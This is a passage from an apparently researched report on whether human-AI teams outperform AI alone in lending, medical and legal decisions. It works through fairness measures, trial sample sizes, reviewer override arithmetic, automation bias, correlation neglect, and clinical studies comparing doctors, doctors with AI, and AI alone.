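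The software looked fair when judged by costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The scores were unfair when judged by patients' health. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. In a simulation that removed the difference in health at each score, the share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

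A more capable AI would not have solved this, since a perfect forecast of costs would still have favored white patients. A study that used costs to measure accuracy would also have counted it as a mistake when a doctor chose a sicker patient who cost less. Proxy outcomes can therefore bias a comparison in favor of AI alone, because the AI is trained to predict the proxy while the person may be aiming at the real goal.

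In this hospital, though, the doctors corrected very little. They had the final say over most enrollments, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Software trained to predict chronic illnesses would have given 29.2%. Changing what the software predicted would have done far more for fairness than having doctors review its advice, but people had to notice the problem first, which Obermeyer and colleagues did by checking the scores against diagnoses and laboratory tests.

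### Fixing the fairness test in advance

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) precisely defines what it means for one algorithm to do better than another on accuracy and fairness together. It describes each algorithm with three numbers: its average error in each of two groups, and the size of the gap between the groups on a chosen measure of fairness. One algorithm dominates another if none of its three numbers is higher and at least one is lower. The same numbers can describe people working with AI. Showing that AI alone is more accurate and fairer than they are takes more than dominance, because the AI has to be better on both accuracy and fairness.

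Missing outcomes do not always prevent a conclusion. When fairness means equal selection rates, Liu and colleagues can construct replacements for some existing algorithms that make fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. But this result compares algorithms that use the same information, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who knows about a hospital contract that isn't in the file.

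Researchers also need safeguards against their own choices skewing the result. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) set the goals beforehand, then use one part of the data to look for a better algorithm and the other to test it. Since a lucky split could make a useless change look good, they repeat the process with several splits and take the median p-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if there were no real improvement. They accept the improvement only if this median is below 2.5%, half the usual threshold. Using data from the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, they found that the software could have been much fairer without becoming less accurate.

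### How many cases fairness takes

Suppose the AI and the team both have error rates near 10% in each of two groups of people. Researchers want to know whether the gap in error rates between the groups is two percentage points smaller with the AI than with the team.

An error rate *p* estimated from *n* cases has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.09/*n* here. The comparison uses four such rates, one for each group under the AI and one for each group under the team. If the four samples are independent, their variances add up to 0.36/*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. This gives

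*n* = 2.8² × 0.36 / 0.02² ≈ 7,056.

The trial therefore needs about 7,000 cases per group per arm, or 28,000 in total. Detecting a two-point difference in overall accuracy takes only about 3,500 cases per arm, or 7,000 in total.

The trial may need even more people. Only applicants who would have repaid count towards a false positive rate, so if half of a group would default, the trial needs about 14,000 applicants from that group in each arm. It is harder to find enough people from small groups. Non-white women, for example, made up 8% of the Dane County cases, or about 150 people. Decisions by the same officer also tend to be similar, which raises the number needed again. Researchers need fewer cases when the AI and the team judge the same people and every outcome is known. If the AI's mistakes and the team's have a correlation of 0.5, researchers need half as many cases.

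In Wang and Baiocchi's review, the median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. A trial of that size has about 2,500 decisions, so finding no significant difference in fairness is very weak evidence that the AI and the team are equally fair. To show that the AI is "no worse", researchers have to say beforehand how much worse a result they would tolerate, and testing against a limit of two points again takes about 7,000 cases per group per arm.

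### The same team a year later

People change how they use advice as they get used to it. In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that such a judge may stick to familiar habits and ignore the score, but might come to rely on it if it appeared in every case. They also model judges who follow advice less when it flags more people than they can handle, or when they see it make mistakes. A trial's result could therefore depend on how many cases come with advice and where the researchers set the cut-off for a flag.

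Raji and Liu's evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, not from watching judges change. Earlier researchers tested the Dane County data for effects of one case on later ones and found none, but acknowledged their test may have been too weak to detect any.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a long trial should measure. The immediate effect is what advice does the first time someone gets it. The habituation effect is the further change after repeated use, and the two add up to the total effect. If advice makes loan officers 5 points more accurate on the first day, but a year of use takes away 7 points, they end up 2 points less accurate than with no advice, even though a one-week trial would have shown a gain. A long trial should also measure the skilling effect, which is whether using AI has made people better or worse at deciding by themselves. This is measured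 by comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it.

To measure all of these, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some officers always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop on different dates. On any given day, researchers can compare experienced users with officers seeing the advice for the first time. In simulations where officers gradually came to rely on the AI, this design estimated the total effect better than randomizing case by case only if the trial was large enough. When the habit was strong, it needed more than about 175 officers, and when the habit was weak, more than about 3,700.

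Ignoring habits can cause large errors. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and constant use makes officers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that gives advice in a random half of cases would underestimate by 6 percentage points the benefit of giving it in every case. These officers become more accurate by deferring to the AI more often. If they end up approving everything it recommends, the bank can no longer compare AI alone with a real team.

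Only 51 of the 274 trials looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi's method also relies on the AI staying the same throughout the trial, but language models often change during that time. A recession or a new type of fraud can change the cases as well.

A bank that lets AI alone decide all its loan applications also can no longer repeat the comparison that justified doing so. It could keep sending a random 5% of applications to a team of people working with AI, and compare how much the error rates of the AI and the team differ between two groups of applicants. With 100,000 applications a year, split evenly between the groups, the bank would still need at least a year and a half to detect a difference of two percentage points between the AI's gap and the team's.

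## When does a human reviewer make a better AI worse?

If the roofer's bank finds that its software makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers, it still has to decide whether an officer should review each recommendation. Review makes the decisions more accurate only if more than half of the officer's overrides are right, which is harder to achieve as the software improves.

### How good a reviewer has to be

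Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake count equally. The AI is right with probability *a*. The person overrides a wrong answer with probability *r* and a right answer with probability *s*. (In the first section's formula, *r* was the share of all recommendations that people override. Here it covers only the wrong ones.) With two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it, so the team's accuracy is

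T = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The first term counts the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the mistakes that the person corrects. The team beats the AI when (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *as*, which means

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects 6% of its right answers, a ratio of 6.7.

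| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 48 | 83.2% |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 54 | 88.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 57 | 91.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 59 | 93.5% |

This reviewer improves any AI that is right less than 87% of the time, which is *r*/(*r* + *s*), and worsens any AI that is right more often. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a 99% accurate AI makes few mistakes to catch and gives many right answers that the reviewer could spoil. A reviewer who caught 40% of that AI's mistakes would improve on it only if they rejected fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers. In practice *r* would probably fall too, because the mistakes a very good system still makes are likely to be hard for anyone to spot.

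The required ratio changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. At the roofer's bank, a default costs nine times as much as a wrongly refused loan. If the officer reviews only the loans the software would approve, and 95% of those borrowers would repay, the required ratio falls from 19 to about 2. The officer in the table would then make the bank money while making its decisions less accurate. A hospital might keep a reviewer for the same reason if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

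### The same reviewer and two groups

Human review can also make decisions more equal but less accurate. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time for one group of applicants and 80% for another group of the same size, and the reviewer from the table checks every case.

| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 95% | 91.3% |
| Second group | 80% | 83.2% |
| Average | 87.5% | 87.25% |
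| Gap | 15 points | 8.1 points |

AI alone is a quarter of a point more accurate on average, but the team has a smaller gap, so the better choice depends on which matters more.

When *r* and *s* are the same in both groups, review multiplies the gap by (1 − *r* − *s*), which is 0.54 here. A reviewer who ignored the file and tossed a coin would have *r* = *s* = 0.5 and would close the gap completely, because decisions in both groups would be right half the time. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is correcting unfairness. In this example, the second group gains 3.2 points and the first loses 3.7, so neither arrangement counts as fairer if each group's error rate is among the measures declared in advance.

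The bank could do better by reviewing only the second group. Accuracy would then be 95% for the first group and 83.2% for the second. The average, 89.1%, would be higher than with AI alone, and the gap, 11.8 points, would be smaller. Selecting people for review by sex or ethnicity may be unlawful, but the bank could instead select files that are hard for the software, such as those with a short credit history.

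Reviewers may also treat the groups differently. If the officer wrongly overrides 15% of the AI's right answers in the second group instead of 6%, accuracy for that group falls to 76% and the gap between the groups grows to 15.3 points. Review would then make the decisions less accurate and less equal than the AI's alone.

### What 106 experiments found

The review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone shows how often human-AI teams have beaten the AI alone. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 results. To combine results from tasks with different scoring systems, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive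 *g* means the team did better.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The third row is the most relevant to the claim about future AI because it covers tasks on which AI already outperformed people. On those tasks, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

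The experiment with hotel reviews and bird pictures, described in the first section, fits the arithmetic. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so people needed the same ratio, 2.7. People could classify birds well alone, and they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures. On hotel reviews, people alone did little better than chance, and per 100 reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected.

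The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner when choosing among fixed options (−0.27), and decisions about loans, bail and diagnoses are mostly of this kind. Teams did slightly better when creating something open-ended, such as text or images (+0.19), but with only 34 results this could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

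Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Their participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and some experiments used as few as 15 images. Laboratory teams may not resemble those in real workplaces. Journals may prefer some results to others, although the authors expect that they would favor studies in which teams succeeded. Results also varied greatly, and the review only partly explains why, so −0.54 can't be used to predict the effect at a particular bank or hospital.

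In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work helps. The review therefore provides strong evidence about teams in which a person decides after receiving the AI's input, but little about other kinds.

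### Newer AI and longer conversations

The review is also old by AI standards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of its experiments used simple classifiers and took place before today's leading language models existed. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since run a new review limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers and a second AI checked samples. By October 2026 the review had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). When the researchers removed eight unusual experiments, the −0.35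 shrank to −0.20 but remained clearly negative.

So the problem did not disappear with newer AI. But the second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the great majority of those reviewed never measured AI alone. The new review also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, and leaves out the simpler predictive models that many lenders and courts use. Because it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, most of the systems tested are probably older than the best ones now available.

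Some human-AI teams beat the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyze 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 71% of the time. People who could talk with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time, raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were not just copying it.

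Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to 1,621 people in an earlier experiment. Some of them received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In a conversation, a person can question a step or supply a missing fact, and the AI may then find an answer it had missed. This gives people working with AI an advantage over AI alone, at least with models of GPT-4o's strength. A stronger model would probably answer many of these questions correctly without help, leaving less for the person to add.

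Expertise may help too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organized 24 quiz matches in which 23 expert players chose when to rely on AI agents. The teams beat both the experts alone and the AI alone. Players missed 3.9% of their chances to use a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.7%. By contrast, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that in earlier face-matching studies, people who received an AI's advice never became more accurate than the AI.

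### Trusting too much and too little

People can reject good advice or accept bad advice. Automation bias is a form of the second mistake, in which people accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. In a mammography experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they got wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions misled experienced radiologists too, though less. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. If this is common, *r* falls as AI improves, even though reviewers then need a higher *r*.

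Automation bias can't by itself make a team worse than its AI, however. A reviewer who accepts everything has *r* = 0 and *s* = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. The bank pays for a useless check and may feel safer than it should, but it loses accuracy only when a reviewer rejects right answers.

People often reject right answers from an AI. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people rejected good advice about 14 times in every 100 cases and bad advice about 10 times. The AI was right in 77 of the 100, so people overrode about 18% of its right answers and about 45% of its wrong ones. That made them 2.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but improving on an AI that is right 77% of the time requires a ratio above 3.3. Reviewers like these would improve an AI only if it was right less than about 72% of the time.

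When people reject good advice from an AI, researchers often call it algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms. Vaccaro and colleagues list negative attitudes towards automation among the reasons, and physicians have ignored good advice too. But distrust may not explain all of it. Berger and colleagues' participants had usually committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people may be just as reluctant to change their minds for a colleague.

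Whatever the cause, rejecting too much of the AI's advice can make decisions much less accurate. In one of the ten datasets, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. These people could have been much more accurate if they had accepted more of its advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who trusts the AI the right amount can still make mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%.

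Now suppose the doctor and the AI both noticed the same shadow on the X-ray. The AI's flag may then add almost no information, so the chance of disease may still be close to 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%, and may treat a healthy patient. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

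Amin and colleagues work out what the mistake costs when a person estimates a quantity, such as how much a borrower will repay. The strength of each source is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. In the following example, both the person's evidence and what everyone knew beforehand have a precision of 1, and the AI's evidence has a precision of *α*. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who weighs both sources by their true precision, but treats them as independent, has an expected squared error of

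1/*P* + 2*λα*/*P*², where *P* = 2 + *α*.

The first part is the error the person would make if the sources really were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by overlap. The AI alone has an error of 1/(1 + *α*). For an overlap of one half, the table compares both errors with that of a perfect combiner, who knows exactly how the two judgments are related.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who counts evidence twice | Perfect combiner |
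|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.385 |
| 1.9 | 0.500 | 0.345 | 0.381 | 0.344 |

When the AI is only as good as the person, the team beats both, even though the person counts the evidence they share twice. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.4, the AI alone does better than the team. The team does worse when more of the evidence is shared. If the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence, a weak AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. If the person has more than three quarters of it, the team never beats both the person and the AI, however good the AI is.

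Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people working with AI if AI keeps improving and people never learn to allow for the overlap. If people combined the evidence perfectly, AI alone would never outperform them in this model.

### What a perfect combiner would do

The last column contains the best theoretical argument for keeping a person involved. A perfect combiner never has to do worse than the AI, because it can always copy the AI's answer. It departs from that answer only when its own information makes another one more likely to be right. If that ever happens, it does better than the AI, however accurate the AI is. On this view, a team does worse than its AI only because it is badly designed or badly trained.

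The argument is valid, but the gain may be small. In the last row of the table, the AI already has 95% of the person's evidence, and even a perfect combiner reduces the error only from 0.345 to 0.344. A slightly imperfect reviewer could easily add more error than that. The combiner also doesn't have to be a person. If the loan officer adds the hospital contract to the file, the bank still needs someone to talk to the roofer, but it may not need that person to make the decision.

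A person who knows nothing that the AI doesn't has less to contribute. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can often improve their decisions just by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. But if that is the best they can do, only legal or ethical considerations justify involving them.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) applies these ideas to decisions that a person makes with AI advice. It recommends that an institution hide the advice while the AI is weak, show it when the AI is moderately good, and let the AI decide alone once it is strong. While the AI is weak, some distrust protects people from double counting. Developers can also improve the team without making the AI more accurate, by training it to detect what people usually miss.

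### How close real teams come

Reviewers can't learn when to override an AI if nobody tells them how their overrides turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included such feedback. A typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice.

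Compared with whichever did better alone, people or AI, teams with feedback averaged +0.12 and teams without it averaged −0.17. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help people only if they can find out whether similar explanations tend to accompany right answers.

This evidence is suggestive at best. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The positive averages are also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or negative. In three studies with more detailed records, people learned to agree more often with a better AI when they had useful information to learn from. That brings a team's performance closer to that of the AI alone, but not above it. Feedback is also scarce in some of the jobs that matter most.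 A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

In another design, called learning to defer, the AI decides most cases and refers the rest to a person, who decides them without having to judge the AI's advice. Suppose the AI keeps 90% of cases, on which it is right 97% of the time, and refers the other 10%, on which it would be right only 60% of the time. If people are right on 80% of the referred cases, total accuracy rises from 93.3% to 95.3%. People can be much worse than the AI overall and still help, as long as they are better on the cases they receive. The benefit disappears if a future AI beats people even on its hardest cases, or if the AI can't identify which cases those are.

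Referral can also take account of differences between groups. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several AI models, each specialized for a different group of patients. For every image, another part of the system determines how much weight to give each model and whether to use a clinician's reading, without being given the patient's age, sex or race. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and clinicians' workload than with methods designed only for fairness or only for cooperation. This is some evidence against AI alone, since the methods designed only for fairness use no clinician, but a better trade-off may not improve both accuracy and fairness.

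In a referral system, AI decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest. In the example, AI decides nine tenths of them. If such a system turns out to be the most accurate and the fairest, it would be a mistake either to remove people from every decision or to have them review every decision.

Software can also withhold an AI's doubtful predictions. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this with emergency records from two American hospitals. One model predicted which patients would die, need intensive care or return within 30 days. A second model withheld from the clinician any predictions it flagged as likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the AI was better than the clinicians, the two together, with suppression, were more accurate than the clinicians alone and no less fair. When the clinicians were better,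 they were at least as fair without the AI.

Those results show augmentation, which is a weaker result than outperforming AI alone. The clinicians' responses were also simulated. The researchers assumed that clinicians always accepted warnings about certain high-risk patients, accepted 20% of other warnings, and never accepted an AI assessment that a patient was less ill than they thought. Real clinicians might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is safe.

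The tie-breaking tree that Berger and colleagues tested comes closest to matching AI alone. Its second person never sees the AI's answer, so neither automation bias nor distrust can affect that person's vote. The values of *r* and *s* for the tree come from the same averages as those for advised people.

| Arrangement | Wrong AI answers overridden (*r*) | Right AI answers overridden (*s*) | Ratio |
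|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | 45% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Tie-breaking tree | 27% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Needed to beat an AI that is right 77% of the time | | | 3.3 |

The tree corrects fewer mistakes than advised people do, but it spoils less than half as many right answers. On these averages, it is almost exactly as accurate as AI alone, because it corrects about six answers in every 100 and spoils about six. It did better than AI alone in some datasets and worse in others. With the same *r* and *s*, it would be less accurate than an AI that was right 85% of the time.

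Choosing better tie-breakers could raise that limit. Berger and colleagues could group people by skill in five of the datasets. When one of the weakest performers had one of the strongest as a tie-breaker, the tree was 17 percentage points more accurate than the weak performer with AI advice. Even the strongest performers gained 5.6 points from a tie-breaker as good as themselves. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and call a senior doctor only when the junior and the AI disagree. Across the ten datasets, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. This arrangement might beat AI alone for longer than ordinary review would, but the hospital would have to pay a junior doctor for every case and a senior doctor for many, costs that AI alone avoids.

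### The chess teams

Chess shows how such an advantage can shrink. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs using three computers won against a field that included grandmasters with strong computers. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at guiding their machines, and argued that a good way of working together could let people and computers beat both stronger players and stronger computers.

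Chess programs have since become far better than any person, so people have much less to correct. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use programs and gives them days to think about a move, yet top-level games now nearly always end in a draw. These draws make it very hard to show that a player with a program is still better than the program alone, though they don't prove that people contribute nothing.

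Chess especially favors AI alone because the whole position is on the board, so a person has no private information to add. The loan officer who hears about the roofer's hospital contract does have private information, and that advantage could last longer than the chess players' advantage did.

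## Does AI alone now do better than doctors who use AI?

The most direct recent tests of the claim come from medicine, where several studies have scored both AI alone and doctors using AI. The claim's best-known advocates also work in medicine. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, predicts that AI alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs an AI clinic company.

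### The JAMA essay

In their essay, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI already equals or beats licensed doctors at five mental tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors may lose skills as they come to rely on it.

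They then argue that a doctor who reviews a better AI's decisions will usually make them worse. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person lowered performance on tasks where AI already did better, as well as research on algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. If that is right, a senior specialist may not be a better reviewer than a junior doctor, because the specialist knows more but is also more reluctant to take advice.

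The essay makes an exception for radiology, where its authors think doctors and AI work best together. They think so because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors at reading scans, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians. The exception fits the essay's argument, since a doctor has more to add where the AI is weaker.

Much of the essay's evidence compares AI with doctors who had no AI. In 159 simulated consultations, specialists rated AMIE, a Google system, better than primary care doctors at drawing out the patient's complaints (97% favorable ratings against 50%). AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. On 56 hard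 cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

One of the cited trials followed real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That difference is large and matters to patients, although part of it may be because software can check on them more often. The trial again compared the AI with standard care, not with a doctor using the same software.

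All of this supports the first premise of the argument for AI alone, that AI makes fewer mistakes than people alone. The essay's choice of evidence also deserves some caution. According to epocrates, the essay dismissed a review of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but the essay's clearest clinical example comes from GPT-4, which is also out of date. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, so both could profit if regulators accept the argument.

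### The same six patients, two years apart

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave doctors written descriptions of real patients and asked for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Some doctors could use GPT-4, while others had only conventional resources such as medical databases. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors.

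Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the problem was how the doctors had used the AI. They kept the same cases and scoring scheme but gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others wrote down their own answer before consulting it. The software then listed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, criticized both and invited the doctor to discuss them.

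| | Goh, Gallo and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Doctors using the AI did better in the second trial than in the first, though the AI itself had not improved, so a better way of working together closed most of the gap. This supports the point that a fair test has to include a well-designed team. It also weakens the essay's use of the 2024 result, which came from doctors who had a chatbot and little guidance.

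The difference between 85% and 87% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points, so it does not show that doctors using AI caught up with AI alone. Everett and colleagues scored AI alone on just 30 answers, five for each of six patients (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 preprint). Among doctors who answered before using AI, using it raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

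The trial also suggests that an AI asked for a second opinion may copy the doctor's. Everett and colleagues had told the software to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. When it had already received that answer, its independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If it was copying, a doctor who took its agreement as confirmation would have been counting their own opinion twice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctor's influence can improve the AI's advice or make it dangerous. A hospital could avoid the problem by recording the AI's answer before anyone shows it the doctor's.

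### Good advice that doctors left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026) is a larger and newer test with harder questions. It uses 100 cases in which primary care doctors had sent questions to specialists at Stanford. The researchers rewrote the cases to protect the patients' privacy. Panels of specialists rated 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

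A plan scored higher if it included the appropriate actions and left out the inappropriate ones, and serious mistakes counted more. The best AI system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Wu and colleagues then had 101 American doctors each write plans for six cases. For two cases they could not use AI, for two they could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The doctors did better when they had access to AI but still scored below the leading AI models working alone. Some never used the AI. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

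If doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made in these chats to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4, according to a calculation. As a simplified example, suppose a patient needs ten things done. The doctor thinks of six and the AI of eight, with five in common, so together they have nine. If the doctor accepts only one of the AI's three extra ideas, the final plan has seven. That is more than the doctor's six but fewer than the AI's eight, even though the doctor thought of one thing the AI missed.

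This points to an unusual team, in which a person can add to the AI's plan but cannot delete from it. Such a team would use the doctor's knowledge without losing good AI suggestions that the doctor distrusts. It would also pass on every bad suggestion from either side, which matters more for dangerous drugs than for blood tests. And it beat only GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it, in short conversations, which is easier to beat than the best AI system with well-written instructions.

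A second AI might also catch what the first one misses. Wu and colleagues found that combinations of models from different companies could outperform the best single model, provided a strong model did the final review. Different models make somewhat different mistakes, as a doctor and an AI do. Accuracy would therefore justify involving a doctor only if the doctor added something that a second AI could not.

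Part of the AI's lead may come from how plans were written. Although the automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor could therefore lose marks for not writing down a step they would have taken, such as telling a patient to come back if a rash spreads.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

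Many medical AI tools now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA is built on the open model Llama 4.

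Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. The paper presents this as a success for assistance but includes a warning. Readers can also use its figures to work out how CORA would have done alone.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
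| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points better than the physicians using it. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but ended up wrong in 67 cases where it had been right. To match an AI this accurate, reviewers have to be seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to go wrong where the AI is right, but these physicians were only about three times as likely.

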